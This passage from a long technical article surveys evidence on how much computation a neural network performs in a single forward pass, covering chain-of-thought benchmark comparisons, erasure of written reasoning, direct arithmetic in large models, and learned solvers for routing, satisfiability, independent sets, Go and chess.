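Depth may still limit longer chains. In the 32-layer Llama models, the bridge entity became readable at around layer 9 on average. If every recall took nine layers, these models would have room for only three, which would fit the large models' drop to chance at four hops. But Yao and colleagues' network chained four facts in 12 layers, so recall does not have to take nine layers. No experiment so far has compared large models with different numbers of layers but the same access to facts at every depth.

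Storage does not explain every failure either. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave three people's birth years, three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for the birth year of one of those other people. After training on a trillion tokens of general text, transformers with 8 billion weights scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The facts were in the prompt and two layers of attention are enough for the task, so neither where the weights store facts nor a lack of depth explains the result. The most likely explanation is that ordinary text gives a model little practice in chaining lookups, and that larger models and more training make up for this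 only slowly.

If the obstacle is that a model must store facts at several depths, it grows with the number of hops. A fact that could appear at any point in a four-hop question would have to be usable at four depths, and the training data would have to use it in each position. Written reasoning removes this requirement. Once a model has written "John Lennon", it can look up his spouse in the next pass, so one copy of each fact is enough. Written steps would therefore help even with questions that need very little serial computation.

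## Large models tested with and without written reasoning

Most benchmarks for language models mix many kinds of question. Researchers have often run them twice, telling the model to reason step by step in one run and to answer immediately in the other. If the depth of a single pass limits everyday performance, written reasoning should help most on questions with many dependent steps and little on the rest. The results broadly fit this pattern, but other causes can produce it too.

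### Where written steps help

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that tested models with and without written reasoning, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that amount to running a small algorithm, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

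"To CoT or not to CoT?" also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern as in its review of earlier studies. Written reasoning raised accuracy by up to 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and by up to 41.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. It made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. It also gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, although models often fail at two-hop questions when they have to answer directly.

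On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, as much as 95% of the total gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. On the rest, accuracy was nearly the same with and without written reasoning. Because the equals-sign criterion includes the response, it partly selects questions on which the model wrote equations, so it cannot identify in advance which questions will benefit.

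Sprague and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helps more with planning or with execution. Suppose Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says that this is 20% too many. Planning means turning the story into the expression 48 / 1.2, and execution means calculating that the answer is 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short program and then answer immediately, work through the program in writing, or pass it to a Python interpreter. For many models and datasets, having a plan and then answering immediately gave only a small part of the gain from written reasoning. Most of the gain came from executing the plan in writing, and using the interpreter usually worked better still.

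This supports the idea that written steps help a model carry intermediate results forward, but does not show that a single pass is too shallow to do so. Execution also requires exact arithmetic, which networks often fail to learn even when they have enough layers.

The study applies less well to today's models because it tested models from 2024 or earlier that were prompted to write out their steps, whereas developers now train many models to write long reasoning. A step-by-step answer also uses far more computation than a direct one, and Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining several direct answers.

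### A pre-registered test on five benchmarks

Kurtulush classified benchmarks by how much serial work they need, to predict which would gain from written reasoning. The study used three open models and up to 800 questions per benchmark, and it cost less than $5 to run. Kurtulush limited direct answers to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. The limit for written reasoning was 2,048 tokens.

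| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B: direct / written | Llama-3.1-8B: direct / written | Qwen-2.5-32B: direct / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% / 91.1% | 13.8% / 73.6% | 39.9% / 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% / 84.3% | 4.7% / 63.3% | 31.9% / 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% / 78.7% | 68.8% / 71.3% | 82.0% / 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% / 90.5% | 82.2% / 85.5% | 94.5% / 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% / 45.7% | 51.8% / 61.0% | 62.2% / 85.4% |

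Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks and 0 to 5 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush had wrongly expected it to reduce accuracy on the last two, thinking that extra tokens would only add noise. The HumanEval results are hard to interpret because a limit of 256 tokens leaves room for a whole function, so the comparison is between writing code straight away and explaining it first. Kurtulush has no explanation for the 28.7-point drop in the smallest model.

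Kurtulush registered the hypotheses publicly before running most of the tests, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results. But he had already seen one model's scores on GSM8K and MMLU, which he disclosed in the registration. He also corrected scoring errors in an earlier version of the paper.

The classification of the benchmarks is the weakest part of the study. Kurtulush gave each benchmark a single label, such as "a chain of dependent operations" for GSM8K, and then had another language model, Gemma-2-27B, label 964 individual questions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.293, below the target of 0.7 set in advance. The two sets of labels matched on 96% of GSM8K questions and 87% of MATH questions, but on only 59% of MMLU questions, 4.3% of HumanEval questions and 1.5% of ARC-Challenge questions.

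Kurtulush argues that the disagreement doesn't matter, because the hypotheses depend only on whether a task is deep or shallow. This defence is reasonable for ARC-Challenge, where both main competing labels are shallow, but it fails for HumanEval, because Gemma moved most of the questions from an intermediate class to the deepest one. The deepest class is also a doubtful label for GSM8K, whose problems take only two to eight steps. The study therefore provides good evidence that written steps help these models with mathematics, but much weaker evidence that complexity classes explain why.

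Comparing problems within one benchmark avoids some of these difficulties. Kurtulush grouped GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in their solutions and MATH problems by a rough count of equations. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Steps in the solution | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K, written | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
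| MATH, direct | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH, written | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |

Accuracy without written steps fell steeply as solutions got longer, while accuracy with them hardly changed. On GSM8K, the model directly solved about half of the problems with up to three calculations, but fewer than a fifth of those with four to six. The last GSM8K column contains only 14 problems, so 7.1% is a single correct answer. Problems with longer solutions also tend to contain more text and quantities, which may make them harder regardless of the network's depth.

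### Replacing reasoning that the model has already written

*Ceiling of a Task* also ran its erasure test on ordinary mathematics. Each model had to state a final answer as soon as its written reasoning had been replaced. The researchers tested three DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights and the larger Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. They also tested Qwen3-32B on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

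Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 points on AIME 2025. Random tokens, repeated copies of the question and an empty reasoning block gave results within 11 points of the filler. Without the reasoning, the models scored between 13% and 33% on MATH-500, with the largest model scoring highest.

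Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark. The model had already finished reasoning by then, and one of the sentences usually contained the answer, so it only had to find that sentence. The result therefore doesn't show that the order of the steps is unimportant. Shuffling individual tokens instead reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy to zero on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, about the same as with an empty reasoning block.

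The researchers also cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning partway through on AIME 2024 and checked whether the correct answer already appeared in the part they kept:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Correct answer appears in it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

At each point, the model was right slightly less often than the answer had already appeared in its written reasoning, so it could rarely complete the remaining work in one pass. The figures in the middle column are probably a little too high, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and can turn up in a long calculation by coincidence.

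These experiments are strong evidence that the models used their written reasoning to reach their answers. They are a less reliable measure of what a single pass could achieve, because the replacement text can itself lower accuracy. A Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning scored 78.2% on MATH-500 with its reasoning and 27.4% with an empty reasoning block. It scored 15.7% when random tokens replaced the reasoning, and 7.9% when the tokens of its own reasoning were put in random order. Since the model scored 27.4% with no reasoning, the two lower scores partly reflect the harmful effect of the meaningless text.

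### How hard a problem larger models can solve in one pass

Larger commercial models do much better at direct arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models 1,000 problems with five to seven nested operations, like (((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) × 2) + 9, and told them to answer immediately. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. Accuracy ranged from 11.0% for the open model Qwen3-235B to 99.8% for GPT-5.5.

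Pairs of models from the same developer give a rough idea of the trend. The table shows accuracy without written steps, with the earlier model first.

| Models | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.5 | 23.2%, then 99.8% | 33.2%, then 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, then 4.6 | 45.8%, then 61.7% | 71.8%, then 65.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, then Qwen3.5-397B | 11.0%, then 18.9% | 69.6%, then 99.3% |
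| GLM-4.7, then GLM-5 | 12.4%, then 11.9% | 31.5%, then 42.2% |

Later models usually do better, but the size of the change varies widely. If the GPT-5.5 result is right, a model can comfortably perform five to seven dependent operations in one forward pass. A large increase in the number of layers probably did not cause this improvement, because OpenAI has said that its current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Better training for this kind of arithmetic is a more plausible cause.

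These figures warrant caution. Baherwani and colleagues accessed the models through an outside service and relied on a setting to switch off reasoning. They could write the beginning of Opus 4.5's reply to prevent it from starting with a calculation, but they could not do this for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. They warn that results for those three may have selection effects, meaning that the scored answers may not be a fair sample.

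The service may also affect scores. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication through the service and 90.6% when the researchers ran it locally, a difference larger than several of the changes in the table. Results on short synthetic problems are also weak evidence of how a model will do on problems like those in AIME, where it first has to find a method.

### Other explanations for the drop in accuracy

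A reasoning model may do badly when forced to answer immediately simply because it has had little training in doing so. Its training rewards answers that follow long reasoning and normally includes nothing like an empty or meaningless reasoning block. Small changes of format can also have large effects. When Baherwani and colleagues placed lists of animals or fruits before the answer, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model gave long answers instead of short ones.

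Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained to answer directly still do much worse than models that write out their steps. Kurtulush cites an experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, who trained a model with 6 billion weights to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems. It scored 5.2%, compared with 20.6% for a version that wrote out its steps. Deng and colleagues found a similar gap for Mistral 7B. The two kinds of test also agree fairly well on competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, scored about 33% on MATH-500 with its reasoning removed, and Qwen-2.5-32B, which has no separate reasoning phase, scored 31.9% on MATH when answering directly.

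Direct scores can also be too high. A model that saw a test question in training can recall the answer without doing the steps, which makes the loss from removing written reasoning look smaller than it is. To check this, Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test on GSM-Symbolic, a version with different names and numbers. Written steps still added 60 to 65 points in all three models, so memorised answers don't explain the benefit. But Qwen-2.5-32B's direct accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, a loss of almost a quarter of its score, possibly because it had memorised some of the original problems.

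Kurtulush made no such check for MMLU and ARC-Challenge. When researchers introduced ARC-Challenge in 2018, no system did significantly better than guessing (about 25%), whereas his three models scored between 82% and 95% without written steps. Better models probably account for much of this improvement, but the questions have been public for years. High scores also leave little room for written steps to help, since a model that scores 94.5% without them can gain at most 5.5 points. The lack of benefit on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that their questions are shallow.

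The 32-token limit causes a smaller problem in the other direction. It prevents a long derivation but leaves room for a line such as "48 / 1.2 = 40", so some direct answers may have included a written step.

Written steps may help partly by giving a model more room to compute, even without adding serial depth. Baherwani and colleagues found that putting the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on nested arithmetic from 45.8% to 57.0%. This fixed filler adds width but no dependent steps. For Opus 4.6 the increase was 30 points, although selection effects may have inflated it. Extra computation may not explain every gain, since in one test on Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers blocked it from receiving any information about the question.

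The most basic limitation of these tests is that a model can lose accuracy without written reasoning even on a task that has a shallow solution. *Ceiling of a Task* tested Qwen3-14B on which way up a coin was after four steps, each of which either flipped it or left it alone. The model was right 99% of the time with its reasoning and 46% with filler, which is no better than guessing. This is the parity problem, which a single layer can solve. Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning gave an unusually large gain for a non-mathematical topic on MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions, but these require two independent judgements that can be made in parallel.

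Chains of arithmetic have shortcuts too. In the nested expression above, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 6 turns a number x into 3x − 6, and the last two operations turn a number y into 2y + 9. A network can combine these into the single rule 6x − 3 before it has computed that x is 12, and then get 69 in one step. It can combine the operations in longer chains like this in pairs, as with a product of permutations. Many school word problems reduce to expressions like this. A model that fails them without written steps may have enough layers but not have learned to combine the operations.

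## Learned shortcuts for hard search: routing, satisfiability and board games

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, and 100 cities allow about 4.7 × 10¹⁵⁵ different tours. A small trained network can produce tours for 10,000 different 100-city maps in six seconds, and these tours are on average 4.5% longer than the shortest.

NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, so it does not rule out learned shortcuts. Typical maps have regularities that a network can learn, and a slightly longer route is usually good enough. When the network's first answer isn't good enough, a program can sample more answers and keep the best, or repair the one it has. Serial depth matters less here than in the arithmetic and permutation problems, because the main obstacle is the number of candidates.

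### Building a tour one city at a time

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, trained a network with two parts. The first, the encoder, runs once for each map. It turns each city's two coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers, then uses three attention layers to add information about the other cities to each vector. The encoder adds no position vectors because the order in which the cities are listed doesn't matter. The average of the final vectors summarizes the map.

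The second part, the decoder, adds one city at a time:

- It combines the map summary with the vectors of the first and the latest city on the tour. The rest of the tour no longer matters, since the remaining task is to get from the latest city back to the first through all the unvisited ones.
- An attention step turns this combination into a query vector q, using only the unvisited cities.
- Each unvisited city j gets the score 10 × tanh(q·kⱼ/√128), where kⱼ is a vector computed from the city's own. The tanh function keeps every score between −10 and 10. Visited cities get a score of minus infinity.
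- Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the decoder picks a city.

A tour of 100 cities takes 100 dependent choices, although the encoder has only three layers. Each chosen city has the same role as a written token because later choices build on it, and the decoder cannot undo a choice.

Training used no solved examples. For each random map, the network drew a tour by sampling from its probabilities. The best earlier version of the network built a second tour for comparison by always taking the most probable city. If the sampled tour had length 8.3 and the other 8.1, training made the sampled choices less likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.2. The second tour showed roughly how difficult the map was, so the network wasn't penalised for a map on which every tour was long. Training used 128 million maps and, for 100 cities, took about 46 hours on two graphics processors.

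The table shows how much longer each method's tours were than the shortest, averaged over 10,000 new maps.

| Method | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | Time for 10,000 maps of 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde (exact solver) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 minutes |
| Always go to the nearest unvisited city | 17.2% | 22.9% | 24.7% | Under a second |
| Farthest insertion (simple classical rule) | 2.4% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 7 seconds |
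| Network, most probable city each time | 0.3% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 6 seconds |
| Network, best of 1,280 sampled tours | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1 hour |

The network did better than the simple rules, but the exact solver, Concorde, found optimal tours in a twentieth of the time the network took to sample. The times are only roughly comparable, because the network ran on a graphics processor and Concorde on 32 processor cores. Even so, Concorde could have solved about nine million maps of 100 cities in the time it took to train the network. Random maps of this size are not hard for a good solver, even if the worst case is.

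Training a network is useful when no fast specialised solver exists. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, vehicles with limited loads supply customers from one depot. LKH3, a leading classical program, took 13 hours to solve 10,000 problems with 100 customers. A network by Kool and colleagues took 8 seconds, and its routes were 7.3% longer. Sampling reduced the excess to 3.7% but took two hours. The team used the same design settings for several other routing problems, which normally need separate algorithms.

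Local repair is another way to add search. The 2-opt method removes two links from a tour, reconnects the pieces the other way, and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. On 100 cities, it reduced the excess length of tours produced by Deudon and colleagues' network from 8.4% to 5.2%.

Larger maps are harder for these networks. The excess length in the table grows with the number of cities, even though Kool and colleagues trained a separate network for each size. Larger maps also require much more computation. The encoder compares every city with every other, so 10,000 cities need 10,000 times as many comparisons as 100. According to *Attention, Filling in The Gaps for Generalization in Routing Problems* (2022), this makes the original design unable to handle large real-world problems.

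### A network that searches for satisfying assignments

In routing, a tour 2% longer than the shortest is still useful, but in satisfiability, an assignment that violates one condition out of a thousand does not satisfy the formula. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT on formulas made of conditions called clauses. A clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" holds if at least one of its parts, called literals, is true.

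NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with a node for every literal and every clause. For the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂), the graph has four literal nodes and two clause nodes. In each round, every clause node first updates its vector using messages from the literals it contains. Every literal node then updates its vector using messages from its clauses and from its opposite literal. In the example, x₂ receives messages from both clauses and "not x₂" from neither, which points towards making x₂ true.

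The network uses the same weights in every round, so more rounds add serial depth without adding weights. After the last round, it computes a number for each literal and averages these numbers to predict whether the formula is satisfiable.

During training, Selsam and colleagues told the network only whether each formula was satisfiable. To keep it from relying on crude statistics, they built the formulas in pairs that differed in one literal out of about a thousand. For each pair, they added random clauses until a standard solver found the formula unsatisfiable, then reversed one literal in the last clause to make a satisfiable one.

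NeuroSAT was trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running for 26 rounds on each, and then correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables. It almost never classified an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable. On satisfiable formulas, the literals' votes typically stayed weakly negative for several rounds and then suddenly became strongly positive. By then the literals' vectors had separated into two groups, and setting one group to true and the other to false usually satisfied the formula. Selsam and colleagues recovered solutions for 70% of the satisfiable formulas this way, although NeuroSAT had never been trained on solutions.

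NeuroSAT solved more of the harder formulas when it ran for more rounds. Formulas with 200 variables have 2¹⁶⁰ times as many possible assignments as the largest in training, and it solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones in 26 rounds and 25% in 104 rounds. With 512 rounds, it also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded small graph problems, a type absent from its training.

NeuroSAT learned a search procedure that can run for as long as needed, but it was far less reliable than standard solvers, which handle some practical formulas with millions of variables. Selsam and colleagues saw no obvious way to close the gap.

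### The hardest formulas lie near a threshold

The difficulty of solving a random formula depends mainly on α, the number of clauses per variable. In 3-SAT every clause has three literals, so a random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8. A formula with N variables therefore has 2ᴺ × (7/8)^(αN) satisfying assignments on average. With 100 variables and α = 3, that is about five trillion, and a solver can find one easily.

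The average number of solutions drops below one at α ≈ 5.19, but a typical formula becomes unsatisfiable earlier, at α ≈ 4.267, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. Well above the 4.267 threshold, solvers soon run into a contradiction. Near it, solutions are rare or absent and solvers get little early sign that a partial assignment will fail, so running times rise sharply.

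In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues measured difficulty by the size and depth of a calculation. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) instead varied α, using about 5,000 random formulas with at most 10 variables. They presented some as menu puzzles, in which each diner accepts a meal if it includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The models had to write out their reasoning step by step. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. Among satisfiable formulas, the models did better when there were more solutions, as a method that partly guesses would.

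DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning on long written reasoning, did better near the threshold than the other models did on easy formulas. It tried values for variables, worked out the consequences, and backtracked when it reached a contradiction, while GPT-4o chose values greedily and never backtracked. R1 still made mistakes, such as stopping before it had covered every branch or overlooking one clause out of 48.

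We can learn little about NP-hardness from these results, because ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, which a simple program can check in a fraction of a second. The models had room to write, so their failures came from not searching systematically. R1's success suggests that training can largely fix this, and all five models are now old. Only much larger formulas would test whether a model has learned to avoid exhaustive search.

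### Networks and classical solvers in 2026

In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared graph networks with classical methods on larger random formulas, including 4-SAT, which has four literals per clause and is much harder near its threshold than 3-SAT. They trained the networks on formulas with up to 256 variables and, in testing, ran them for twice as many rounds as a formula had variables.

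Focused Metropolis search, the strongest classical method, was also one of the simplest. It starts with an arbitrary assignment, picks a violated clause at random, and proposes to flip one of its variables. It accepts the flip if the number of violated clauses would not rise. If the number would rise by k, it accepts the flip with probability ηᵏ, where η is 0.37 for 3-SAT.

The first two columns of results give the share of solvable formulas with up to 256 variables that each method solved. The last two give the estimated largest α at which each method would keep solving typical formulas as they grow.

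| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Limit of α, 3-SAT | Limit of α, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | At most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT (a later network) | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Formulas stop being satisfiable | | | 4.267 | 9.931 |

On 3-SAT, QuerySAT came close to the classical methods, but on 4-SAT both QuerySAT and NeuroSAT fell well behind. Both networks also got worse on formulas larger than those in training, while the classical methods remained stable. On formulas with 1,024 variables near the 3-SAT threshold, NeuroSAT took about 15 seconds and QuerySAT 134, compared with 2 for focused search.

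The first two columns may slightly overstate how well focused search does, because Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as solvable if any of their methods solved it, and long runs of focused search produced most of those solutions. The estimated limits do not depend on this count, and they show the same order on 4-SAT.

### Greedy rules as a baseline

Some reports of neural success compared networks only with slow or weak classical methods. An independent set is a group of points in a graph with no links between them, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. In 2022, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber reported that a graph network did as well as or better than existing solvers on problems of this kind with up to a million points. For independent sets, they compared its running time with that of an algorithm they tested only on graphs of up to 500 points.

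Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared a graph neural network with a simple rule for finding large sets of points in which no two are neighbours. The rule repeatedly picks the point with the fewest remaining neighbours, then deletes it and its neighbours from the graph. On random graphs where every point had five neighbours, the rule found sets about 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million points, it was more than 10,000 times faster.

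In a reply to that comment, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) objected that sparse graphs are unrepresentative because greedy rules should do well on them. They pointed to their results on colouring dense graphs, where their network showed the potential to beat greedy methods. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had already partly conceded the first point, since they regard these sparse graphs as easy and propose graphs with more than 16 neighbours per point as a proper test. But a network's losing on easy graphs is a poor reason to expect it to do better on harder ones.

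The dispute is weaker evidence about amortisation than it looks, because this network trains from scratch on each graph. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) compared more recent AI methods, including ones trained in advance, with classical algorithms on the same problem. The leading classical solver, running on a single processor, consistently outperformed the AI methods, some of which often failed to beat the greedy rule.

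### The difficulty of producing hard examples

A network that learns from solved examples needs millions of them, and solving each one can be slow when the problem is NP-hard. Researchers therefore often generate problems whose answers they already know. In satisfiability, for example, a program can choose an assignment first and then write only clauses that the assignment satisfies.

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that a polynomial-time generator of correctly labelled yes-or-no instances must leave out part of any NP-hard problem, unless NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt. Such a generator uses only polynomially many random bits, and anyone can rerun it on those bits to check the label. The bits are thus a short proof of the label, whether it is yes or no. If the generator covered every instance of an NP-hard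 problem, both answers would always have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP. Unless that is the case, the instances it produces form an easier task than the original problem.

An easier problem can still be hard. A yes-or-no version of factoring large numbers also has short proofs for both answers, and no fast method for it is known. But Yehuda and colleagues showed that generated data can be misleading. Their task was to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of examples, and a program then made 99 variants of each using edits that preserve the label. A network trained on this data scored 94.2% on new examples made in the same way, but its accuracy was much lower on larger queries that the prover had labelled directly.

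The theorem does not apply to training methods that need no labels. Kool and colleagues' network learned from the lengths of its own tours, and in Skenderi and colleagues' experiments, NeuroSAT did much better when trained without labels than with them. The original NeuroSAT was trained on labels from a standard solver, which was practical only because such solvers easily handle formulas with 40 variables. At the sizes where a learned shortcut would be most useful, solvers are slow, so reliable labels are scarce.

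### A proven obstacle on random problems

Many random problems resist fast algorithms, and worst-case hardness cannot explain why. A standard example is finding the largest group of points that are all linked to each other in a random graph, where each pair of N points is linked with probability one half. The largest group has about 2 log₂N members, and a simple greedy method finds a group about half that size. Richard Karp asked in 1976 for a fast method that does better, and nobody has found one.

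In the worst case, the guarantee would be far weaker than half, so random graphs are easier than the hardest ones. But every algorithm still seems to stall at the same point. Random K-SAT has a similar gap. For large K, formulas remain satisfiable up to about 2ᴷ ln 2 clauses per variable, while known fast algorithms stall near (2ᴷ/K) ln K. For K = 10, these expressions give about 710 and 236.

Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, traces such gaps to how near-optimal solutions are arranged. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) defines the version needed for proofs, in which the two solutions may be for different but related random problems.

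Because of this gap, stable algorithms cannot always find near-optimal answers. An algorithm is stable if its answer changes only slightly when its input does. If such an algorithm runs on a random graph, and again each time one of the graph's links is replaced until the whole graph is new, the overlap between its current answer and its first answer starts out complete and ends up very small, because the first and last graphs are unrelated. Since the answer changes only slightly with each replacement, the overlap must at some point fall in the forbidden middle range, where at least one of the two answers is not near-optimal.

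A graph network with a fixed number of rounds is stable, because changing one link affects only the points within that many steps of it. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) describes proofs that limit what local algorithms of this type can find on sparse random graphs. The first proof ruled out independent sets larger than about 85% of the maximum size, and a later one lowered the limit to half the maximum, which local algorithms do reach.

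This is one of the few cases where a fixed depth provably limits a network on typical inputs, without relying on an unproved conjecture. Skenderi and colleagues point out that the limit no longer applies if the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, as it did in their tests. Even without this limit, their networks fell short of the classical methods. The proof does not directly cover transformers, in which every position can draw on every other in a single layer.

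The property does not rule out fast algorithms that are unstable. Random systems of linear equations modulo 2 can have it, but Gaussian elimination still solves them quickly. Elimination is unstable because a small change to one equation can alter the whole solution.

### What search adds in Go and chess

In board games, ratings give a rough measure of how much search helps, because they place the same system with and without search on one scale. A player rated 400 Elo points above another should score about ten times as many points in games between them.

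AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, combines a network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search explores the more promising moves, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and chooses the move it has explored most. During training, the program played against itself using this search, and the network learned to predict the moves the search chose, which made later searches stronger.

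With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing the most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. One pass through the network was therefore enough to play at about the level of a professional, but the full system was 2,130 points stronger. With that difference in rating, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000.

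In training, the search ran the network about 1,600 times in 0.4 seconds. At that speed, it could run the network about 20,000 times in five seconds, which is about 14 doublings from a single run. Each doubling therefore added about 150 points on average, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 70%. The later doublings probably added less than the early ones.

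In chess, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* goes further in storing search in weights. The DeepMind study trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores that the engine Stockfish 16 gave every legal move in about ten million games. To play, the transformer scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking at any later position. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. This rating is not comparable with the Go ratings.

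The network's failures come from seeing one position at a time. Its input doesn't show which positions have already occurred, so it can allow a draw by repetition. In overwhelming positions, many moves have a predicted win rate near 100%, and the network may keep switching between them without finishing the game. In the Lichess games, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such cases, so the rating reflects a small amount of search.

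*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) gives examples of what a network can recognise in one pass. The network found the only drawing move in a position where the defender can build an unbreakable fortress, and it found a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. These are selected examples, and a network trained on millions of games may have learned the patterns that make such plans work, even though the plans look like the results of deep calculation.

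Worst-case theory has little to say about these games, because their boards have a fixed size.

### Conditions for a successful shortcut

Amortisation works best on problems where a nearly correct answer is still useful. On the 3-SAT formulas that QuerySAT failed to solve, it violated on average only about 7 clauses in every 1,000. That is an excellent result if the goal is to satisfy most clauses, but a formula is solved only when every clause is satisfied. A tour or a chess move with an error of similar size would usually be good enough.

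Learned shortcuts also depend on new problems resembling the ones in training, including in size. Within those limits, networks seem to learn regularities that hold across most instances, such as which cities belong together or which king positions are safe. Near a satisfiability threshold, solutions are rare and such regularities are weak, so the networks have less to store and methods that search each formula separately do better.

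How quickly a program can check an answer determines how much search can add at runtime. A program can measure a tour or test an assignment almost instantly, so drawing many candidates and keeping the best takes little computation. Go has no quick test of whether a move is good, so AlphaGo Zero's search has to rely on the network's estimates of later positions.

Training a network to learn search shortcuts is worthwhile only if many similar problems follow and the best specialised solver is slow. In Kool and colleagues' tests, both conditions held for vehicle routing, but for travelling salesman maps of 100 cities the best specialised solver was already fast.

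These successes are also limited evidence of what a single pass can do. The routing network chooses one city at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, and NeuroSAT solves larger formulas only by running for more rounds. The chess network comes closest to replacing search with a single pass, because it scores each move without examining any later position. However, it learned to do this from billions of Stockfish's evaluations, each produced by a search.

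## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the order of the amino acids, and for decades it looked like a search among an astronomical number of shapes. In 2020 a Google DeepMind network called AlphaFold 2, which has a fixed number of layers, predicted most of the shapes in a blind test to within about the width of an atom. It beat every rival by a wide margin, whereas the networks for routing and satisfiability mostly lost to the best classical programs.

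### Levinthal's count and the lattice model

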